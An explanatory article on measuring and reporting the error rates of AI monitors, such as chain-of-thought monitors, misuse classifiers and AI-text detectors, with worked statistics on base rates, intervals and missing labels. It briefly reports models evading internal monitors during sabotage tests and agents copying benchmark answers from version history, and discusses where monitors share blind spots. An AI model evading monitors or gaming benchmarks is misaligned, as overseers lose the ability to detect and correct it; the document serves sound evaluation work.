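# Reporting the performance of AI monitoring tools when their detection accuracy is uncertain

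## What do sensitivity, specificity and precision say about a monitor?

An AI monitor reads a system's behaviour or output and flags suspected cases of what it is built to detect, such as deceptive model answers, hijacked agent sessions or machine-written text. People act on the flags by stopping an agent, refusing a request or questioning a student about an essay. A monitor can flag a harmless case or miss a bad one. Developers and buyers usually know only roughly how often each mistake happens, which makes it hard to report what a monitor has found, compare it with another tool or decide whether to adopt it.

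Current models work through hard problems in written steps, known as a chain of thought. Some monitors are language models that search another model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or deceit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes such monitoring on full agent runs inside the company, and a parallel system for every outside use in which the model operates tools. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their monitors. All three companies report detection figures, but there is no standard benchmark for comparing them.

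Classifiers that screen conversations for misuse work more like a spam filter. Anthropic built one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about nuclear weapons development, and runs it on part of its Claude traffic. Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that a provider can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful ones and none of the benign ones.

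Detectors of AI-written text are the most familiar example. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, which flagged about 97% of fully AI-written texts and none of 9,687 human-written ones. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.

### Flags against the truth

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions through a monitor, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor flags 90 of the bad sessions and 999 of the harmless ones. A two-by-two table counts the sessions by whether they were flagged and whether they were bad.

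| | Bad session | Harmless session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives, TP) | 999 (false positives, FP) | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 98,901 (true negatives, TN) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | share of true cases that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
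| Specificity | share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 99% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless cases that it flags; one minus specificity | FP / (TN + FP) | 1% |
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of all cases that are true cases | (TP + FN) / all | 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are true cases | TP / (TP + FP) | about 8% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly | (TP + FP) / all | about 1.1% |

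Sensitivity uses only the column of bad sessions, and specificity uses only the column of harmless ones, so neither changes just because bad sessions become more common. Precision uses the top row, which includes sessions from both columns, so it depends on how common bad sessions are.

High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high specificity, or vice versa. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a 2026 study of web pages, the detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period, so its specificity was nearly perfect. But its sensitivity on machine-written texts in languages other than English was 0.708, which means it missed nearly three in ten.

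The counts depend on what the user treats as one case. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) evaluates a monitor for agents that leak data, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of individual calls. The monitor flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, where an episode is a whole run of many calls. The per-call rate measures the workload for a company that sends each flagged call to a reviewer. A company that halts the agent at the first flag needs the per-episode rate.

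### How the base rate sets precision

Take N cases with base rate b, and a monitor with sensitivity s and false positive rate f. There are N × b true cases, and the monitor flags N × b × s of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The denominator is the flag rate. For the agent sessions, b is 0.001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so precision is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%. About eleven alerts in twelve are false. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alerts alongside the same 90 true ones and raise precision to about 47%. Raising sensitivity would help much less, since a monitor that caught all 100 bad sessions but kept the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of only 9%.

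The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, always with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When true cases are rare, the formula implies that more than half of the flags are correct only if the false positive rate is below roughly the base rate times the sensitivity. If one session in a thousand is bad and the sensitivity is 90%, the false positive rate must be below about 0.09%.

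People tend to overlook this, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must predict an agent's misconduct from its early steps, gives a much milder example. If 8 of 100 queries are malicious and a monitor has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 44% of the queries it flags are malicious. In the benchmark's own results at that 8% base rate, none of the seven models listed kept its misses to 25% while reaching a precision of 70%. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical runs, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%. The 8% is a stand-in for the rate of misconduct by models, since it describes malicious queries from users.

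A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the example of the agent sessions, a reviewer finds 90 of the 100 bad sessions by reading the 1,089 flagged ones instead of all 100,000. Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what follows a flag, since a false alarm that takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time does less harm than one that leads to an automatic ban or an accusation of cheating.

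### Why accuracy and test-set precision mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. For the monitor above it is (90 + 98,901) / 100,000, or 98.99%, so a vendor could truthfully call it "99% accurate". A tool that never flags anything scores higher, at 99.9%, because it gets all 99,900 harmless sessions right, but it catches no harmful sessions. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that always predicts the more common class.

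Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Anthropic reports 96.2% accuracy for its nuclear classifier, which flagged 94.8% of harmful prompts and produced no false positives. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand had been harmful, the same classifier, with the same error rates, would have had an accuracy of 99.995%.

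Precision on a test set has the same weakness. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a monitor that detects agent failures, on a test set where 144 of 165 runs had failed. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. The paper acknowledges this and warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

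*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out the F1 score because it combines precision and sensitivity, and so changes with the share of harmful cases in the benchmark. That share is much higher than in real-world use, where misuse is rare. It is safer to report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, and to compute precision for the base rate the user expects.

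### Moving the threshold

Most monitors produce a score and flag a case when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Pramod and colleagues, for example, use monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. If a lower threshold raises the session monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 98% and its false positive rate from 1% to 5%, the company catches 8 more bad sessions but gets 3,996 more false alerts.

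The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Desai and colleagues argue that wrongly accusing a human writer is far worse than missing an AI text, which calls for a high threshold. An operator who fears sabotage by an agent may prefer a low one.

Sometimes the threshold is implicit in which verdicts count as a detection. The detector GPTZero sorts essays into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human" and attaches a level of confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use raised the false positive rate by an order of magnitude.

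Developers can also choose a monitor's threshold to produce a target flag rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tuned several of Anthropic's misuse classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. A flag rate is easy to measure because developers don't need to know which conversations are actually misuse. A monitor that flags 0.05% of traffic cannot wrongly flag more than that, but its flag rate doesn't show how much misuse it misses.

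A similar trade-off appears across different monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a benign counterpart. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54). The correlation is only moderate, and some models did better than others on both measures.

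The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the monitor scores a random true case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank cases no better than chance, and 1 means that every true case scores above every harmless one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing research results.

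When bad sessions are rare, AUROC can hide large differences in how many false alerts monitors raise. For example, a hypothetical monitor A scores half of the bad sessions above every harmless one and ranks the rest at random. Monitor B scores half of the harmless sessions below every bad one and ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but A can catch 50 of the 100 bad sessions with no false alerts, while B must flag about 25,000 harmless sessions to catch as many. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one real detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076 when 2% of runs are attacks.

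Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate is more informative if that rate is low enough. Pramod and colleagues allow rates of up to 10%. At 10%, the 100,000 sessions would produce 9,990 false alerts, and precision could not exceed 1%.

### Why the error rates are uncertain

The calculations so far treat sensitivity and the false positive rate as known. In practice, both are uncertain for four reasons. First, many tests contain few cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a false positive rate of zero for two text detectors based on 200 human texts, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero. Second, the reference labels, which a test treats as the correct answers, can be wrong. The human annotators of *PreAct-Bench* agreed only moderately (0.464 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Third, conditions in deployment may differ from those in the test. The misuse classifier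 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry set and 26.05% in a harder one. Fourth, whatever is being monitored may adapt to the monitoring. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

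## How precisely can a test measure a monitor's error rates?

A test covers a limited number of cases, so its result depends partly on chance. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 90% might flag 86 of 100 bad sessions in one test and 94 in another. Researchers express this uncertainty as a range called a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, which means that if they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, not for wrong reference labels or differences between the test and real use.

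*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Intervals for a proportion

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate are all proportions, so the same formulas work for each. The best-known formula, for an observed proportion p in n cases, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

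This formula assumes that results from repeated tests would follow a bell curve around the true rate. That approximation is poor when n is small or when p is close to 0 or 1, and good monitors have error rates close to 0. If a monitor makes no mistakes in 20 verdicts, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 20 correct verdicts don't prove that the monitor never errs.

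Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true rate. With 100 cases, intervals from this formula that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did better. It includes every candidate rate that lies close enough to the observed one, and it calculates "close enough" from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

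(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its upper end is the rate that would produce the observed count or a lower one 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce the observed count or a higher one 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval.

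| Test result | Observed rate | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 bad sessions flagged | 90% sensitivity | 60% to 98% | 56% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 bad sessions flagged | 90% sensitivity | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |
| 10 of 1,000 harmless sessions flagged | 1% false positive rate | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Sensitivity and specificity need separate intervals because sensitivity is measured on harmful sessions and specificity on harmless ones. Adding 100,000 harmless sessions to a test would make the estimated false positive rate far more precise but would not change the interval for sensitivity. A vendor that advertises a test on 10,000 cases may have measured sensitivity on only 50 of them.

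Tests often include few of the cases that matter most, so the error rates measured on those cases are imprecise. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find reasoning errors in 237 written solutions to physics questions, 107 with an error and 130 without. When it could not see the correct answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 76.9% of the flawed solutions and left 82.2% of the sound ones unflagged. If the solutions were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals would be about 68% to 84% for sensitivity and 75% to 88% for specificity. The researchers were most interested in solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since these resemble misconduct that leaves an acceptable result, but they had only 24 of them. A monitor that flagged 12 of the 24 would have a sensitivity interval of 31% to 69%.

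### The rule of three

When a monitor makes no false positives in a test, its true false positive rate may still be above zero. Suppose that the true rate is f and that the n harmless cases are independent, which means that a mistake on one case does not make a mistake on another more likely. The monitor leaves each case unflagged with probability 1 − f, and leaves all of them unflagged with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

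(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to misses, so if a monitor catches all n bad cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n.

The bound is one-sided, since it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end and puts its upper limit at about 3.7/n, so a report should state which kind it uses.

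Under the rule, a test with no false positives sets a lower upper limit on the false positive rate when it includes more human texts. With no false positives on the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The same result on the 9,687 human texts that Desai and colleagues used reduces the limit to about 0.03%. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, reported near-zero error rates for Pangram on 1,992 passages from six genres. Even if people had written every passage and Pangram had flagged none, the limit would be 0.15%. The limit for each genre would be higher because it would be based on fewer passages.

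A test needs about 3,000 harmless cases, with none wrongly flagged, to support a claim that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. If the monitor wrongly flags one or two, the test needs more cases.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless cases needed with no false positives | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
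| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor can fail such a test by bad luck. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 0.02%, one fifth of a 0.1% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 harmless cases without a false positive. Using 6,300 cases and accepting up to two false positives raises its chance of passing to 87% while keeping the same standard of proof. The buyer should fix the number of cases in advance, because a vendor who can keep adding cases until the result looks good will pass too often.

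### Epoch AI's test of three text detectors

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of the text detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All of them date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any part.

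Epoch then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write two passages per author. For the first, the model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. For the second, it received only a short request on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain AI texts. Epoch used each detector's default setting and counted an AI text as caught only if the verdict was an unqualified "AI".

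| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human texts wrongly flagged** | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (3.8%) |
| Blogs | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 2 of 165 |
| Fiction | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Scientific writing | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 1 of 165 |
| **Plain AI texts missed** | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| **Imitations missed** | 30 of 297 (10.1%) | 32 of 297 (10.8%) | 53 of 297 (17.8%) |
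| Blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Error rates varied widely by genre, which the overall rates don't show. Originality.ai wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the human fiction but only about 1% of the blogs and scientific writing, so its overall rate of 3.8% depends on the equal mix of genres that Epoch chose. Each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 16 of 33 (48%). With so few passages, the Wilson interval runs from 32% to 65%.

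Some of the misses depend on how Epoch counted "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero can return for a text that is part human and part AI. If Epoch had counted these verdicts as detections, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the imitations instead of 10.1%, and GPTZero 8.8% instead of 10.8%. The change would not have added false positives in this test, because neither detector returned "Mixed" for a human text.

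### What zero false positives proves

If the 495 human passages were independent, zero false positives would imply a true false positive rate of 0.6% or less for both Pangram and GPTZero. But the test used five passages from each author, sometimes with more than one from the same work, and Epoch acknowledges that they are not fully independent. A detector that mistakes one of an author's passages for AI writing may well mistake the other four too. In the extreme case, where a detector always classifies all five of an author's passages the same way, the test amounts to 99 independent cases and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

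The right bound is probably between these two. If each group has m cases and the verdicts within a group have correlation ρ, then n cases give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five passages per author and a correlation of 0.2, Epoch's 495 passages are equivalent to 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. The test results can't show what the correlation is, because a detector that made no errors gives no evidence of whether its errors would cluster. Reporting both ends of the range is therefore safest. For a university that checks 10,000 essays by honest students, the smaller bound allows for up to 60 false accusations and the larger for up to 300.

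Clustering may well affect Epoch's miss rates for the imitations, though Epoch argues that it doesn't, since each AI passage was a separate piece of writing. The three models imitated the same 99 authors from samples of their work, so an author whose style makes imitations hard to detect could account for several misses. Treating each author's three imitations as a single case would widen the Wilson interval for Pangram's miss rate from 7%–14% to about 6%–18%.

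The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports a much smaller test. The Guild, which represents writers in the United States, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detection tools. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%, Originality.ai gave none more than 1%, and Grammarly gave none more than 9%. If these scores count as correct verdicts, each of these three tools had zero false positives in ten cases, which allows for a true rate of up to 26%. Even that limit assumes the results are independent, although the articles came from one organisation and several cover legal disputes.

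But ten articles are enough to show that a tool is very bad. Sidekicker.ai scored all ten between 71% and 100% AI. If each score counts as a flag, the same reasoning in reverse implies a true false positive rate of at least 74% on such articles. The result for ZeroGPT depends on the threshold, which the Guild did not set. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5.3% to 76.3%, so it would have flagged four articles at a threshold of 50% and seven at 20%. The Guild tested no AI-written texts, so its results do not measure sensitivity.

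### Resampling groups instead of single cases

When a test does contain errors, an analyst can estimate how much clustering widens the interval, usually with a bootstrap. The analyst draws cases at random from the test data, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original test. The analyst then calculates the sample's error rate, repeats these steps thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An ordinary bootstrap draws single cases and so treats them as independent. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws whole groups, such as all passages by one author or all sessions from one customer.

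Yeadon and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap because their 237 solutions covered only 79 questions, three per question, and a monitor can misjudge all three solutions to a hard question. They resampled the 79 questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's solutions together. Without access to the correct answers, the monitors had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.637, with an interval from 0.605 to 0.666. The researchers did not resample the eight monitors, so the interval does not indicate how well a different monitor would perform.

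Clustering can add far more uncertainty than this modest interval suggests. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studied how language models play strategic games, using repeated trials that shared a game, a prompt and a history of earlier moves. The cluster-bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the grouping for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled results. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, making it 4.1 times as wide is equivalent to losing about 94% of the sample. A developer who tests a monitor on repeated runs of a few attack scenarios could likewise overestimate the precision of the results by ignoring the grouping.

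Neither form of bootstrap works when a test contains no errors. Every new sample from Epoch's 495 correct verdicts on Pangram would also contain only correct verdicts, so the error rate would be zero each time and the interval would run from zero to zero. The rule of three still gives a usable bound, with the number of independent groups in place of n.

Small samples can make intervals unreliable even when the monitor makes some errors. Arawjo simulated small evaluations and warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases. His software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for clustering also gives intervals with the wrong coverage when data are scarce. They favour Bayesian models, which can represent differences between groups directly.

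### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A test also makes a monitor look more accurate than it is if the developer used the same cases to choose the monitor's threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among 200 harmless test cases. The monitor then has no false positives in the test, however poor it is. A new harmless case has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200 test cases, so the expected false positive rate on new cases is about 0.5%.

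The effect grows when developers try many versions of a monitor, with different prompts or underlying models, and report the best. A version with a true false positive rate of 2% has a 1.8% chance of making no false positives on 200 harmless cases, so if only one version were tested, a perfect score would be good evidence that its true rate is lower. But if a developer tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 30%. The rule of three would then give that version an upper bound of 1.5%, which is below its true rate of 2%.

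Developers can prevent this by choosing the threshold and version on one set of cases and measuring the error rates on a separate set. All cases from the same author, customer or attack scenario should go into the same set, or the second set will contain near-copies of cases in the first. Arawjo notes that systems in which a language model judges other models' outputs rarely have this separation. Epoch avoided the problem in its test by using the detectors' default settings.

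### What garak publishes about its detectors

The open-source tool garak probes language models for weaknesses and uses automated detectors to decide which attacks succeeded. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers test those detectors against labelled responses, some of them labelled by language models. For each detector, garak publishes precision and recall for both successful attacks ("hits") and harmless responses ("passes"). Recall for passes is the same as specificity.

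Only the F1 scores calculated from these figures come with confidence intervals. The developers calculate the intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples, drawing separately from hits and passes to keep the proportion of each the same. They require at least 50 responses but set no minimum for either class, so a detector could qualify with 45 passes and 5 hits. The procedure also resamples responses individually, which makes the intervals too narrow if many responses come from the same attack. A detector that made no mistakes on the test would get an F1 interval from 1 to 1.

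An F1 interval can look reassuring even when the false positive rate is high. In a sample entry in garak's documentation, a detector tested on 100 responses has an F1 score of 0.85 for hits, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.91. Garak's scale rates any score above 0.8 as "excellent". But the detector's specificity is 0.75, which means it flags a quarter of harmless responses. The figures imply that about 47 of the 100 responses were harmless, which gives a Wilson interval for the false positive rate of roughly 15% to 40%. Users have to calculate this interval themselves from the published figures.

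The missing uncertainty also affects garak's main output, the share of attacks that succeed against a model. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval for this share accounts for detector errors when sensitivity and specificity are available. Otherwise, garak assumes a perfect detector, and the interval reflects only sampling variation.

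## What if the correct answers are missing or wrong?

Tests like those in the previous section assume that every case has a correct label. Real traffic has no labels until someone adds them, and reviewers may check only some cases or misjudge others. Missing labels usually hide cases the monitor failed to flag. Wrong labels can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. Collecting more cases of the same kind solves neither problem.

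### Checking only what the monitor flags

Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions. The monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers read them all and confirm that 500 are bad, so precision is 50%. The false positive rate is also fairly certain, because it is about 0.05% (500 false alarms among nearly a million harmless sessions) whether the monitor missed ten bad sessions or three thousand. But sensitivity is unknown, because it is 500 divided by the total number of bad sessions, and nobody has checked the 999,000 unflagged sessions.

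Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias, when patients who test positive are more likely than others to have the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%.

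A standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of all patients with the same scan result. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have the disease, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan was therefore poor at finding disease and good at clearing healthy patients, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

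The correction can fail if anything besides the test result influences which cases get checked. Precision then becomes unreliable too, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains for positive predictive value, the medical equivalent. If the company's reviewers have time for only half of the flagged sessions and choose the most alarming ones, they will probably overstate the monitor's precision.

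Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

### Auditing unflagged sessions

To look for misses, the company can have reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. If they read 1,000 and find nothing bad, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged sessions could still be bad. That is about 3,000 missed sessions, so sensitivity could be as low as 500/3,500, or 14%.

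To show that sensitivity is at least 80%, the company must show that the monitor missed no more than 125 bad sessions, since 500/625 is 80%. That is about one in 8,000 unflagged sessions. To rule out a higher rate, reviewers would have to check about 24,000 unflagged sessions and find no bad ones. At five minutes per session, the audit would take 2,000 hours.

| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Most misses allowed | Checks needed, with nothing found |
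|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | about 6,000 |
| 80% | 125 | about 24,000 |
| 90% | 56 | about 54,000 |

Small audits also give unstable estimates. If reviewers find one bad session among 1,000, the best estimate is 999 misses and a sensitivity of 33%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 95%. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 patients with normal scans have the disease, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none do. They also re-examined a study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and one missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

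### Sampling by score

An audit can need far fewer checks if reviewers concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold, where a reasonably good monitor's misses are most likely. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged sessions scored close to the threshold and the other 990,000 scored low. If the company knows that at least 90% of the misses are among the 9,000, it can demonstrate 80% sensitivity by showing that no more than 112 of those 9,000 sessions are bad. Reviewers can show this by checking about 240 of them, instead of 24,000 sessions, and finding no bad ones.

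The saving depends on the 90% figure, which the company cannot learn from the 9,000 sessions alone. It might estimate the figure from attacks its staff plant in the traffic, but an agent that fools the monitor completely will get a low score. If the company assumes nothing about the low-scoring sessions and finds no attacks in 1,000 of them, the monitor could still have missed nearly 3,000 attacks.

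A cautious audit therefore samples both the sessions near the threshold and the low-scoring ones, then weights the results. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 9,000 sessions near the threshold and 1,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring sessions, each miss they find counts as nine in the first group and 990 in the second, so a single miss among the low-scoring sessions can change the estimate substantially.

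Cronin and Vickers simulated this kind of sampling with 5,000 patients. The chance of a definitive check was about 10% overall, rising from 0.6% for the lowest-scoring tenth of patients to 34% for the highest-scoring tenth. The test's true AUROC was 0.75. When every patient was checked, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. With partial checking and the standard correction, the range was 0.58 to 0.86, which is about as precise as a fully checked study of 100 patients.

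Reviewers can also search for misses without using the monitor's scores. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that groups similar agent actions and directs reviewers to those much more common in one set of runs than in others. In three test collections, reviewers following the tool's order would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order.

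The tool also found agents copying answers from the version history in Commit0, a coding benchmark. After the maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A search like this is good at finding new kinds of misconduct, but it can't replace a random sample, because the actions it selects don't show how much misconduct remains elsewhere.

### Estimating misses with a second monitor

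Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch has marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two monitors. Suppose monitor A finds 500 confirmed bad sessions, monitor B finds 400, and 320 sessions are found by both. A caught 320 of B's 400, which suggests that A's sensitivity is 80% and that there are 500/0.8, or 625, bad sessions in total. Together the monitors found 580 different sessions, so both missed an estimated 45.

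The calculation assumes that the bad sessions B catches are no easier for A to detect than other bad sessions. Suppose another 1,000 bad sessions leave no trace in the text both monitors read. Neither monitor flags them, so the counts stay the same, but A's true sensitivity is 500/1,625, or 31%.

Two monitors built on similar models, or reading the same chain of thought, may well miss the same cases. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine. If two tests use swabs from the same part of the body and the swabs contain no virus, both tests are likely to miss the infection.

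Capture-recapture overstates monitors' sensitivity when they share blind spots, so it is better at showing that a monitor is poor than that it is good. If A had caught only 100 of the 400 bad sessions that B caught, its estimated sensitivity would be 25%, and any shared blind spots would make the true figure lower. The method is more reliable when the monitors use different evidence, such as when one reads the chain of thought and the other reads only network logs. But it can understate sensitivity if each monitor specialises in a different kind of misconduct, because A will catch few of B's cases even if it is good at detecting the kind it specialises in.

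Reviewers can test directly for blind spots that both monitors share only by auditing sessions that neither flagged. They can sample each combination of verdicts separately and scale up the results to all sessions with that combination. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of Begg and Greenes's correction that does this for three medical screening tests.

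### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking examines each agent's actions and chain of thought within 30 minutes of a session ending. The monitor grades suspicious behavior by severity, and people investigate the alerts.

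The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from internal attempts to provoke misconduct. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported.

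Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports is a form of capture-recapture, with the employees as the second monitor. If employees reported a random sample of incidents, the comparison would imply a sensitivity of 100%, but people can report only what they notice. Users easily notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, and the monitor probably detects it too, but both may miss a well-hidden change to a safeguard.

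For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents are conspicuous, and employees report 20 of these. The monitor flags all 100 conspicuous incidents but only 10% of the rest. It has caught every incident that employees reported, but its sensitivity is 190/1,000, or 19%. The number of reports also matters. Even for conspicuous incidents, catching all of 30 reported cases would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 10%.

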